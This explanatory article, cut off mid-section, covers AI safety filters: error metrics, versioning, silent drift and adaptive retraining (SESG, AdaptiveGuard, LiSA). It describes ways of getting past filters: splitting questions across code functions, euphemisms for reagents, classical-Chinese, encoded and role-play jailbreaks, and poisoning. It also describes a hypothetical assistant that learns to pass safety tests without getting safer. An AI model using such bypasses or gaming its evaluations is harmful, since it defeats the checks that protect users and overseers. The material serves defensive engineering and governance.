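# Online Adaptation of Deployed Safety Filters and Silent Policy Drift

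## What a safety filter is and how it can change

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a component of an AI system, separate from the main model, that allows, blocks or escalates requests, answers or actions. Companies that run chat assistants and AI agents also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around this training, and retraining a large model each time is expensive. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the security company Sangfor's filter, gives this as the reason operators add a second, much smaller model only for screening. Such filters can be as small as 0.6 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they add little delay, and engineers can replace one without changing the main model.

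A filtering policy, approved by someone with authority over the system, specifies what the filter should allow and block. The filter only approximates this policy. It already makes mistakes when it is released, and its behaviour can change afterwards, sometimes without anyone deciding that it should.

### The path of one request

Filters sit at several points in a system. *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software library, lists checks on the user's input before it reaches the model, on retrieved documents, on tool calls (the commands an agent uses to run code or query a database) and their results, and on the model's output before it reaches the user. It also lists guardrails that steer the conversation. Input and output checks are the most common.

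Attackers exploit the gaps between these points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways they did this. Some split a forbidden question across several functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, which got the question past the input filter. Others had the model refer to dangerous reagents as food flavourings, which got the answer past a filter that read only answers. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the request together with the answer as the model produces it. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against this classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate input and output filters. That is about half the rate, though 2 is a small number to base a rate on.

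In an invented example, someone asks an assistant how long to boil home-canned beans to prevent botulism. The filter scores the text for dangerous biology on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives it 0.62. Because this is below the operator's threshold of 0.70, the request goes through. At a threshold of 0.60, the filter would have blocked it.

Real filters often return one score per category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free filter for developers, gives an example in which a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the filter flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions, so the developers who use the filter decide what to block.

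A block does not always end the conversation. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 has strong abilities in biology and computer security, and classifiers check every request to it. When a classifier flags a request, the system by default hands it to a less capable model, Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, and notifies the user. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that the checks also cover files, search results and memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The safeguards on frontier AI development were not visible at first, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for its handling of them and decided to make them visible. Users cannot report a mistaken block that they cannot see, so a developer who relies on complaints to find errors would miss it.

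To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight classifier in front of a more accurate one. The first classifier reads all the traffic and escalates about a tenth of it to the second. Only the second can refuse, and it cannot block a harmful exchange that the first fails to escalate.

### Counting the errors

A false block (a "false positive" in statistics) stops a legitimate request or answer, and a miss (a "false negative") lets a harmful one through. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 requests reach a filter in a day, and careful readers later judge 100 of them harmful.

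| | Filter blocks or escalates | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 120 (false blocks) | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks or escalates, here 200 / 10,000 = 2%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, 80 / 100 = 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that fall on harmful requests, 80 / 200 = 40%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 120 / 9,900, or about 1.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.53. Accuracy is of little use when harm is rare, because a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99% of the time, compared with 98.6% for this one.

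The flag rate is the only one of these measures that doesn't require people to judge the requests, so it is easy to monitor but also easy to overrate. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode, on live traffic but without affecting users, and found a flag rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. A low flag rate doesn't show that a filter works, because a filter that missed every harmful request could have a rate of zero. The evidence that the new system had not simply become more lenient came from over 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks.

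F1 can also hide a problem, because it can rise even when the filter misses more harmful requests. If the operator in the example raises the threshold so that the filter flags 100 requests, 70 of them harmful, precision and recall are both 70%. F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.70, but ten more harmful requests get through every day. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed request does, which F1 doesn't take into account.

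The mix of traffic matters as much. On a test set that is half harmful and half legitimate, the original filter, with the same recall and false-block rate, would have an F1 of about 0.88. Ming and colleagues report that on jailbreaks framed as role-play, an early version of Sangfor's filter had an F1 of 0.84 even though it blocked 67% of the legitimate requests in the test.

A filter's recall varies with the kind of harm, so a recall or F1 figure means little unless the test set is also known. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter stopped 85% of a curated set of violations at 9% false blocks, but only 54% of attacks that plant instructions for a tool-using agent, at 10% false blocks. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of another classifier, prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, received higher scores on average than other harmful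 requests. A threshold that looks highly effective on AdvBench may therefore protect less well against those other requests.

### What can change a decision

The botulism request got its answer because of a score and a threshold, but other factors also affected the result. A version of a filter is a fixed, identified combination of everything that determines its decisions.

| Component | Its part in the decision | Example of a change |
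|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into a score | Retraining on a new jailbreak |
| Threshold | Turns the score into a decision | A move from 0.70 to 0.60 |
| Written policy | Instructs the classifier directly, or guides the making of its training data | A new exception for medical questions |
| Rules | Allow or block fixed patterns, whatever the score | A new forbidden term |
| Stored examples | Past attacks with which the system compares a request | A new entry from yesterday's traffic |
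| Upstream embedding model | Turns text into the list of numbers that the classifier takes as input | An update by the team or supplier that owns it |
| Routing | Sends the request to a particular filter, and to a particular model after a block | A different first-stage classifier |

People often call a filter frozen when they mean only that its weights don't change. Ming and colleagues describe adaptive designs that leave the weights alone and revise the rules or prompts, and others that store past attacks and look them up when a new request arrives. Either kind can decide differently from one day to the next.

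The embedding model is the easiest component to overlook, since another team or company may own it. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings of online comments, froze it, and then perturbed the embeddings to simulate an update to the embedding model. The classifier's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it separates toxic from harmless text across all thresholds, fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, the level of random guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

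The experiment shows what such a failure would look like more clearly than it shows how likely one is. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may shift embeddings differently. The disturbance also seems larger than the one degree they report. By their formula for random noise, a shift of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 0.6 of the embedding's length, which rotates the embedding by roughly 30 degrees.

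OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation filter, and it warns developers that policies relying on the model's scores may need recalibration. A developer who blocks content at a score threshold of 0.70 can therefore get different decisions without changing anything. The model name in the developer's code, omni-moderation-latest, stays the same, although OpenAI has also offered a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26.

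### One name, two filters

Fable 5 is the clearest public example of a filter that changed while the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that frustrating users was less harmful than helping someone with a biological weapon. As a safety margin, the classifier deliberately blocked some requests that were very probably harmless.

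In August 2026 Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had moved the boundary between the biology content its classifier allows and the content it blocks. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution" (the rules that set this boundary), consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often, but this figure doesn't measure how often the classifier missed requests it should have flagged.

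The model was still called Fable 5, and for a while that name covered two filters. Anthropic updated its own apps and platform on 6 August and listed Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as still to follow. A customer's question about a lab result could therefore get a different answer depending on where the customer had bought access. A new name does not reliably identify which model answers either, since a user who selects the later Fable 5.2 may still receive an answer from Opus 4.8 (Le Goff, *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*).

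Anthropic announced this change and gave its date. If Anthropic had not announced it, the change would have been a "silent update", which *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines as a material change in behaviour without public disclosure.

### Who approves a change, and when

Safety filters differ in how much they can change before a person approves the change. A person approves each version of a frozen filter before it is deployed, and nothing that determines its decisions changes until the next release.

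A gated update starts from live traffic but takes effect only when a new version of the filter passes set tests. Sangfor's system works this way, although Ming and colleagues call it "self-evolving". Staff confirm that a new threat is real and supply at least 30 examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training examples, discards some, retrains the filter and tests it. People set the test criteria beforehand, and the new version goes into service automatically if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on each earlier threat. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

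Online adaptation goes further by changing the filter while it is in service, based on the traffic or feedback it receives, without anyone approving the individual changes. AdaptiveGuard, a method that Ming and colleagues used for comparison, comes close to this. It flags prompts that look unlike its training data and continually fine-tunes the deployed filter on them. Whoever turns on such a mechanism approves it once, before knowing what the filter will learn.

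The same filter can fall at different points on this scale for different people. When OpenAI upgrades its moderation model, it has approved the release, but a developer whose threshold depends on the model's scores has not.

### Three things called drift

Engineers say "drift" when the traffic changes, when the owners change the policy, and when the filter's decisions stop following the policy. These can look identical on a dashboard. A flag rate that climbs from 2% to 4% may come from a wave of attacks, a stricter policy or a broken filter. Engineers can distinguish them by resending a request the filter has handled before and checking whether the decision is the same.

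If a filter still makes the same decision on an old request, the change is in the traffic. In spring 2026, prompts rewritten in classical Chinese got past Sangfor's filter. The 30 March version had an F1 of 73 on such prompts. The filter had not changed and would have made the same decision on an old request as before. Retraining raised the F1 to 97.

If a filter's decision changes because its owners revised the policy, the filter is working as they now intend. With Fable 5's biology update, for example, a question about symptoms that the filter sent to a weaker model in July got through in August because the policy had been changed on purpose.

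In the remaining case, policy drift, the filter's decisions move away from the approved policy. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes an example. On 9 July 2026, a Codex release changed the prompt of a safety component named Guardian, which then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to a private repository as attempts to steal data. OpenAI withdrew the change within four days, which is good evidence that nobody had meant to forbid such uploads. Guardian had not learned from its traffic. A deliberate edit to its prompt led to decisions that nobody had approved, so policy drift can occur even in a filter that never adapts.

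The cases are not always easy to tell apart. Ming and colleagues mention a bank that noticed its filter was letting through requests for help with gambling, a kind of harm Sangfor had never trained it on. Before anyone retrains the filter, someone has to decide whether the policy already forbids such requests or needs a new clause. If the retraining comes first, the filter starts enforcing a rule that no one has approved, even if everyone would have agreed to it.

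That order is hard to keep because threats change quickly. Ming and colleagues report that new attack variants appear daily, while Sangfor's staff, working by hand, needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat and handled three or four a month. Waiting leaves known gaps open, but letting the filter learn faster gives the operator less time to check what it has learned. The problem is how to keep the filter up to date with new threats while ensuring that it is still the one its owners approved.

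## Why many filters stay frozen between releases

Keeping the filter frozen between releases is the most cautious option, and operators accept the gaps this leaves for four reasons. Test results apply only to the version tested. Attackers write part of the traffic that the filter would learn from. Reliable labels for that traffic arrive late or never. And a blocked user or an auditor may need to know which rule applied. There is a serious objection to each reason, but most of these objections favour faster releases rather than filters that change without approval.

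### A test describes one version

The fullest explanation of the first reason is *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The essay is about language models in general, not filters. Developers currently train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Because the weights are frozen, people use the same model that the evaluators tested, and the evaluation holds until the next release. If the model keeps learning after deployment, people use a series of models that differ from the one the evaluators tested.

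The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months it picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It also learns that people who push back after a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate, so it refuses less often. Nobody has attacked CodeBot or decided to relax it, but the original test results no longer describe its behavior. Testing more often only partly helps, because a system that learns from its inputs also learns from the tests, and it may get better at passing them without getting safer.

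A filter is easier to retest than a general assistant. Its output is a decision that software can compare with a label, so an operator can check a new version against thousands of known cases without human review. Finding new attacks takes much more work, as Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ show.

### What it took to test Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written constitution. For example, the constitution allows help with college chemistry homework but not instructions for making the most tightly controlled chemical-weapons agents. In the final design, the lightweight first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the main model's internal activations into a harm score as the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. In training,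 the engineers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

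The shadow test that produced the 0.05% flag rate ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so it also includes any correct blocks. The improvement is also smaller than it looks in the usual comparison with 0.38%, a figure from an earlier paper. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier system, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. These comparisons are rough because traffic differs between deployments.

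The evidence on attacks took far more effort to collect. Testers competed for bounties of up to $35,000 by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

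1,736 hours is about 43 weeks of work for a single full-time tester. No operator could repeat that for a filter that changes every day, and a smaller test would provide little evidence. With a tenth as many attempts, testers would most likely have found nothing even if the filter had become twice as easy to break. The result also depends on the main model. The probe takes the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as input, so engineers would have to fit and test the probe again if they replaced that model.

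Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether any part of the system changes between releases. To deal with new attacks, they advise developers to keep testing with people, because relying on synthetic tests alone can produce a filter that fits only a limited set of cases. They also advise organisations to build the infrastructure and procedures to test, evaluate and deploy updated systems efficiently. They did the same when attackers got past the earlier filters. They also warn that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure worked as jailbreaks during development, a risk for every release, however good the classifier.

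Even so, a test result can go out of date while the filter stays the same, as happened with Sangfor's filter and prompts in classical Chinese. A test measures a filter against a particular set of attacks, and those can change while the filter is frozen. Last year's test is therefore not proof of protection today. Freezing still makes testing easier, because the old results hold for the old attacks and testers need to examine only what is new. If the filter has changed as well, they have to recheck everything.

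In an essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a middle course called "drift bounds", under which a deployed model may move only a set distance from its tested state before it must be re-evaluated. The Initiative acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea. For a filter, the distance would have to be measured by how many decisions change, because a small change in the weights can flip the decisions on many requests that score close to the threshold.

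### Attackers write part of the input

A filter that learns from live traffic learns partly from people who are trying to get past it. They can send it examples chosen to shift what it allows, which researchers call poisoning. Freezing the filter between releases prevents this, at least until the next round of training.

Freezing also helps attackers by giving them a stationary target. They can try wordings for as long as they like, and one that works today will work tomorrow for anyone they share it with. Persistence can defeat strong filters too. Bounty hunters testing Anthropic's earlier two-stage design found no jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

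The objection is a reason for operators to close gaps quickly once they find them, but not for a filter to learn from traffic nobody has checked. Staff can confirm an attack, label it themselves and train a new version on it, so the attacker supplies the text but not the label. Constantly changing a filter doesn't in itself protect it either, since an update that closes one gap may open another.

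### Reliable labels arrive late or never

A filter gets no dependable signal when it makes a mistake. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests a day, reviewers who read all 200 flagged requests would find the 120 false blocks. The 20 misses are among the 9,800 allowed requests, so reviewers would have to read an average of 490 allowed requests for each miss they found.

Complaints are easier to collect, but they mostly concern false blocks. People who wanted a harmful answer and got it have no reason to report it, and some people who complain about blocks are attackers. A filter that treated complaints as corrections would therefore tend to become more lenient, much as CodeBot did.

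However, labels don't have to come from traffic. When developers generate an example from a written rule, they already know whether it should be blocked. Once staff understand a new attack, they can produce thousands of labelled examples of it within hours. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe performed about as well with labels from a larger classifier as with those from their synthetic data.

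Synthetic examples resolve most of the concern about labels for known attacks, but they don't help with attacks nobody has noticed, because nobody knows what to generate. They also reflect what their makers expect users to write, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic might produce better classifiers. Generated labels are as useful for training the next frozen version as for updating a filter in service. They remove one reason for slow releases, but they don't make it safe to update a filter without a release.

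### Knowing which rule applied

If a user asks why a frozen filter blocked a request last Tuesday, staff can rerun the request on the same version and examine the decision. If the filter has kept learning, the version that made the decision may be gone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the same problem for harmful incidents, where investigators would have to work out whether the cause was the original training, something learned after deployment, or both.

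This is the weakest of the four reasons, because a frozen neural classifier doesn't show which rule it applied either. For example, staff can't tell from the botulism question's score of 0.62 which clause of the policy applied. An adaptive filter that writes its rules in plain language might give a better explanation, since staff could look up the rule and when it was added.

Staff can also reproduce a filter's decisions without freezing it. A filter with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving a copy every hour would take about 430 gigabytes a day, which is affordable for a large service. But a saved copy shows only how the filter decided, not whether anyone with authority approved the rule behind the decision. If the filter had learned that rule from its traffic, the operator would have to tell a user who asked that nobody had approved it.

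### How aviation regulators treat learning in service

Aviation regulators have faced the same choice and have so far been wary of systems that learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for different safety methods for the two. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that designers can establish the safety of learned AI as part of design and validation. Learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to a passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA also holds the designer and developer responsible for meeting safety requirements, a responsibility that is hard to fulfil for behaviour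 a system acquires after delivery.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation trade publisher Halldale, EASA says that under these specifications continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers train the system offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, and operators monitor it in service. The specifications are still a proposal, and the latest version of EASA's technical guidance, published in June 2026, is also a draft (EASA, 2026). Under the 2024 version, EASA will at first keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions, even if the system doesn't learn in service.

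For safety filters, as in aviation, test results apply to the version tested, and someone has to answer for what the system does afterwards. But attackers study a filter and look for gaps, while most of what an aircraft system has to handle, such as weather, doesn't change in order to defeat it. A filter left alone for a year is therefore likely to lose more of its value than an aircraft system would. Aviation does face some security threats, and EASA advises authorities to ask how operators detect cyberattacks and misuse after deployment. A bad filter update can also be withdrawn without grounding aircraft, since the operator can remove it from its own servers in minutes.

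Adversaries therefore make it more dangerous both to learn from unchecked input and to delay updates. Aviation's rules are a good model for how to change a filter, with offline training, documented changes and monitoring, but a poor guide to how often to change it.

### What waiting costs

An invented example shows when speed is worth the risk. A new attack yields 200 harmful answers a day, and a fast update would stop it 9 days sooner than a full release, preventing 1,800 harmful answers. Nine days is a plausible saving, given how long Sangfor's staff needed for each threat when they worked by hand. But the fast update gets less testing, and there is a probability p that it is bad. A bad update wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a day for the 2 days that staff need to notice and repair it, or 20,000 in total. If one harmful answer counts as much as w false blocks, the fast update pays on average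 when

p × 20,000 < 1,800 × w, or p < 0.09 × w.

If a harmful answer counts as 10 false blocks, the fast update is worth releasing as long as its chance of being bad is below 90%. If a harmful answer counts as one false block, that chance has to be below 9%. Engineers who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether to release, because they weigh the harms differently. Help with a biological weapon could count as an enormous number of false blocks, and almost any delay would be too long. A mildly offensive joke could count as less than one.

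The 90% figure assumes, generously, that staff can repair the bad update without losing its protection against the attack. If they have to withdraw it after two days, it prevents 400 harmful answers instead of 1,800, and the break-even chance falls from 90% to about 53%. With equal weights, it falls only from 9% to 8.4%.

Faster detection makes a much larger difference. If staff withdraw the bad update after two hours, it blocks only about 830 legitimate requests, and the break-even chance at equal weights rises from 8.4% to about 69%. An operator who wants to release updates faster may gain more from better monitoring and quick rollback than from extra testing before release.

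That works only if someone notices the bad update quickly. An update that blocks too much brings complaints within hours, but one that reopens an old gap may bring none. Suppose an update stops the new attack but lets an older one through, causing 100 harmful answers a day for 60 days before anyone notices. It then causes 6,000 harmful answers and prevents 1,800, so updating is worthwhile only if the chance of this outcome is below 30%. The weight w doesn't affect this comparison, because both sides are counted in harmful answers.

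### Which parts can change quickly

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that developers separate a model's stable components, which carry its safety behaviour, from plastic ones, which keep learning after deployment. Every component of a filter affects safety, so developers have to separate a filter's components by a different criterion. A component can change within hours if staff can predict roughly what the change will do, notice when it goes wrong and undo it.

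| Component | When to change it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Within hours | Staff can read a rule, try it on recent traffic and delete it |
| Stored examples | Within hours, once staff have confirmed the attack | Staff can delete an entry, though they can't fully predict which similar requests it will affect |
| Threshold | Within hours to block more; at a full release to block less | False blocks bring complaints, while misses stay hidden |
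| Routing | Within hours, between filters that have already passed tests | Sending more traffic to a stronger filter mainly costs computing time |
| Weights | At a full release | Retraining can change any decision, including those on old attacks |
| Written policy | At a full release, after its owners approve it | It changes what the filter is meant to do |
| Embedding model, or a main model whose activations the filter reads | At a full release | It changes the filter's input for every request |

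A bad update is easier to undo in a filter's stored examples than in its weights. According to the Oxford essay, engineers can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The practical remedy for a filter is to restore the earlier weights, which also discards everything useful the filter learned from the update.

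The written policy is the component most likely to change too quickly. When a filter's policy is a prompt, someone can edit it in a minute without retraining the model, so the change can look minor. The faulty change to Guardian's prompt in Codex was an edit of this kind. A new exception for medical questions may affect thousands of requests that its author never considered, so it should go through the same tests as new weights.

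Quick changes also add up. An operator who adds three emergency rules a week has about 40 after three months, and by then the deployed filter may differ considerably from the version that passed the last full test, even if each rule was sensible by itself. An expiry date on every emergency rule limits this drift, because staff must either let the rule lapse or include it in the next release, where they test it with everything else.

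## How filters are made to adapt

Engineers make filters adapt in four main ways. They retrain the classifier on new attacks, add a memory of past mistakes to a fixed classifier, let software write formal rules that another program checks, or use a classifier that reads a written policy along with every request. Each method changes a different part of the filter and leaves different decisions to people.

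### Retraining on a confirmed threat

The most detailed account of retraining in production is Ming and colleagues' August 2026 description of Sangfor's system, SESG ("self-evolving safety guardrails"). The filter is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels a conversation harmful or harmless and gives a reason. Each round of retraining replaces the filter's weights, but the base model it starts from, the data from earlier rounds and the release criteria stay the same.

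A round begins when something harmful gets past the filter. Staff learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, their own test attacks, research papers and security forums. New kinds of harm are harder to spot because the requests look ordinary. Customers report most of them, like the bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. SESG also searches for them. It converts each conversation into an embedding and measures its average distance to the ten nearest training examples. A conversation stands out if it is farther from its neighbours than 99% of the training examples are from theirs. About one in a hundred familiar conversations would also stand out, so the software groups similar conversations that stand out and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations. Staff then judge whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

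Language models then turn the staff's examples of a confirmed threat into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. When only the disguise is new, a model works out the rewriting rules behind the staff's examples. For prompts in classical Chinese, these rules cover old vocabulary, particles and sentence structure. The software applies these rules to requests that Sangfor has already labelled, which span ten categories of harm. Harmless requests in the same disguise train the filter not to block everything in classical Chinese.

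When the harm is new, the models write variations on the staff's examples, for example by replacing poker with baccarat. The harmless half then consists entirely of requests on the same subject, such as how to discourage someone from gambling. If it consisted of unrelated chat, a filter that blocked every mention of gambling would seem to have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

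Another model checks the format and label of each example and sends faulty ones back for repair. It also checks the whole batch. A batch for a new disguise must cover all ten categories, and 20% to 30% of its harmless examples must look like attacks.

The software then uses the deployed filter to choose which examples to keep. The filter classifies each example eight times with some randomness, and an example counts as hard if the filter is ever wrong about it or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps every hard example. It also adds easy ones, half as many as the hard ones in the class the filter handles better (harmful or harmless) and a quarter as many in the other class. Suppose a filter misses most requests for gambling help, so that 1,200 harmful examples and 400 harmless ones are hard. SESG adds 300 easy harmful examples and 200 easy harmless ones, which lowers the ratio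 of harmful to harmless from 3 to 2.5. Swapping the two rates would raise the ratio to 3.6 and push the new filter towards blocking too much.

In tests on gambling requests and role-play prompts, this mix gave F1 scores of 98.6 and 98.4 out of 100, compared with about 90 and 89 when Ming and colleagues trained on the hard examples alone. Training on all 4,000 examples gave 97.3 and 98.5, so the main benefit of the mix is a smaller training set rather than a better filter.

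SESG trains each new version from the original base model rather than the deployed weights, using all the data it has kept from this round and earlier ones. The old lessons therefore stay in the training data, and if a round turns out badly, staff can drop it without leaving traces in the next version. The drawback is that the training set grows with every round.

The test results determine what happens next:

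| Result of the test | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | The new version goes into service |
| F1 of at least 90 on the new threat, but one of the conditions above fails | A repair stage, then another test |
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | The models generate new training data |

If the filter keeps failing on a threat, staff take over. The repair stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the filter tries answers and receives rewards or penalties. Misses carry larger penalties than false blocks. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe needed this stage. In the fifth round, it raised F1 on role-play prompts from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved the results on every earlier threat. But F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on harmful requests disguised in mathematical symbols, which became the next round's target.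 The release rule couldn't prevent this, because it covers only threats that staff have already confirmed. It also compares each version only with its predecessor, so small permitted losses can add up.

All of these figures come from the developer, Sangfor, and its academic partners. They report that a round takes roughly a fifth of the time the work took by hand. That is true if 16 hours is compared with 90 hours by hand, but a round with the repair stage takes 24 hours, which is only 40% less than 40 hours by hand. These times also exclude the period before anyone noticed the threat.

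From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of Sangfor's 15 new threats. A threat counted as closed when the filter passed the release rule, though the attack may still have worked. SESG failed twice on the other threat, an attack in a language for which the generating models write poor examples, and staff took over. As an independent check, Ming and colleagues reproduced published attacks of the three jailbreak types they had trained on. The final version had F1 scores of 94, 97 and 92 on these, two of which were below the 95 that Sangfor requires on its own tests.

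The comparison with other companies' filters needs more care. On false claims about territorial sovereignty, SESG's final version had an F1 of 99, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 had 0.9. A gap that large probably reflects different policies more than different abilities, since a filter is unlikely to score well on a rule its makers never adopted.

SESG leaves staff to decide whether a failure is a real threat and what to do when the software can't fix it. Ming and colleagues keep the first decision with staff because that makes the system harder to poison. They also mention a release review that affects how quickly updates go out, so someone may still look at each version before customers get it.

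### Retraining on whatever looks unfamiliar

The idea of retraining a filter within hours on a few examples predates SESG. Peng and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new jailbreaks and respond quickly, instead of trying to build a filter that withstands every attack from the start. They had a model generate many variants of each observed attack and fine-tuned a filter on them. The filter then stopped many more attacks, including some unlike those in its training data, and refused only modestly more harmless requests. The variants were important to this result, and SESG's 4,000 examples serve the same purpose.

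In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) went further and automated the decision of when to update the filter. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant had to refuse requests such as how to pass a toll point without paying. In their preliminary test, Llama Guard blocked 72% of harmful prompts in plain language but only 12% of the same prompts when they were encoded. Because new jailbreaks often look unusual, they used unusual prompts as the signal to update.

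AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier with 137 million parameters. For each prompt, it calculates a list of numbers, f, that represents the text, and compares it with the average for safe training prompts and the average for unsafe ones. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the average and Σ describes how much the numbers usually vary and how they vary together. With a single number, this is simply the distance in standard deviations. If the usual spread is 2, a value 6 away from the average has a distance of 3. When a prompt is too far from both averages, it triggers an update. The update uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original weights fixed, so engineers can remove it without retraining. Familiar-looking prompts never trigger an update.

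In Yang and colleagues' tests, this detector found 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The filter reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two update steps, and it still had an F1 of 85% on ordinary prompts.

The method fails on harms written in ordinary language, such as a false claim about a disputed territory or bad advice about physical safety, because they can look much like the everyday text in the training data. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on these two kinds of misinformation, the detector didn't trigger training, so the filter's F1 stayed at 19 and 70. The detector did trigger training on gambling requests and on the three jailbreak types, although it marked only 20% to 60% of those examples as unfamiliar. Ming and colleagues still trained the filter on the whole batch, which should have helped it.

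Unfamiliar text can also be harmless. A new product or a new group of customers may bring questions that the filter has never seen, and their distance from the training data doesn't show whether the filter should block them. SESG's search has the same limitation, but in SESG a person judges each group of unusual requests before the filter learns from it.

### Memory around a fixed classifier

A filter can also adapt without changing its weights. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, from Google and Seoul National University. The classifier is a general language model that allows or refuses a request. Users report its mistakes and the decision they think was right, and at the end of each day the system turns these reports into written rules. The next day, it puts the rules that seem relevant into the classifier's prompt.

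LiSA keeps both broad rules and narrow local ones. A larger model writes up to three broad rules from each day's reports, such as that people in confidential jobs may share information that is already public. Software then merges near-duplicates. Broad rules let LiSA apply a few reports to many later cases, but they can be too broad. For example, telling someone that a friend attended a lecture may be acceptable if it was an ordinary public talk but not if it was a fringe event. When similar cases in the memory have opposite labels, LiSA writes local rules that describe the difference.

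The classifier receives at most two broad rules and two local ones with each request. The rules can influence its decision but don't determine it. If no rule qualifies, the classifier decides as it would have without the memory.

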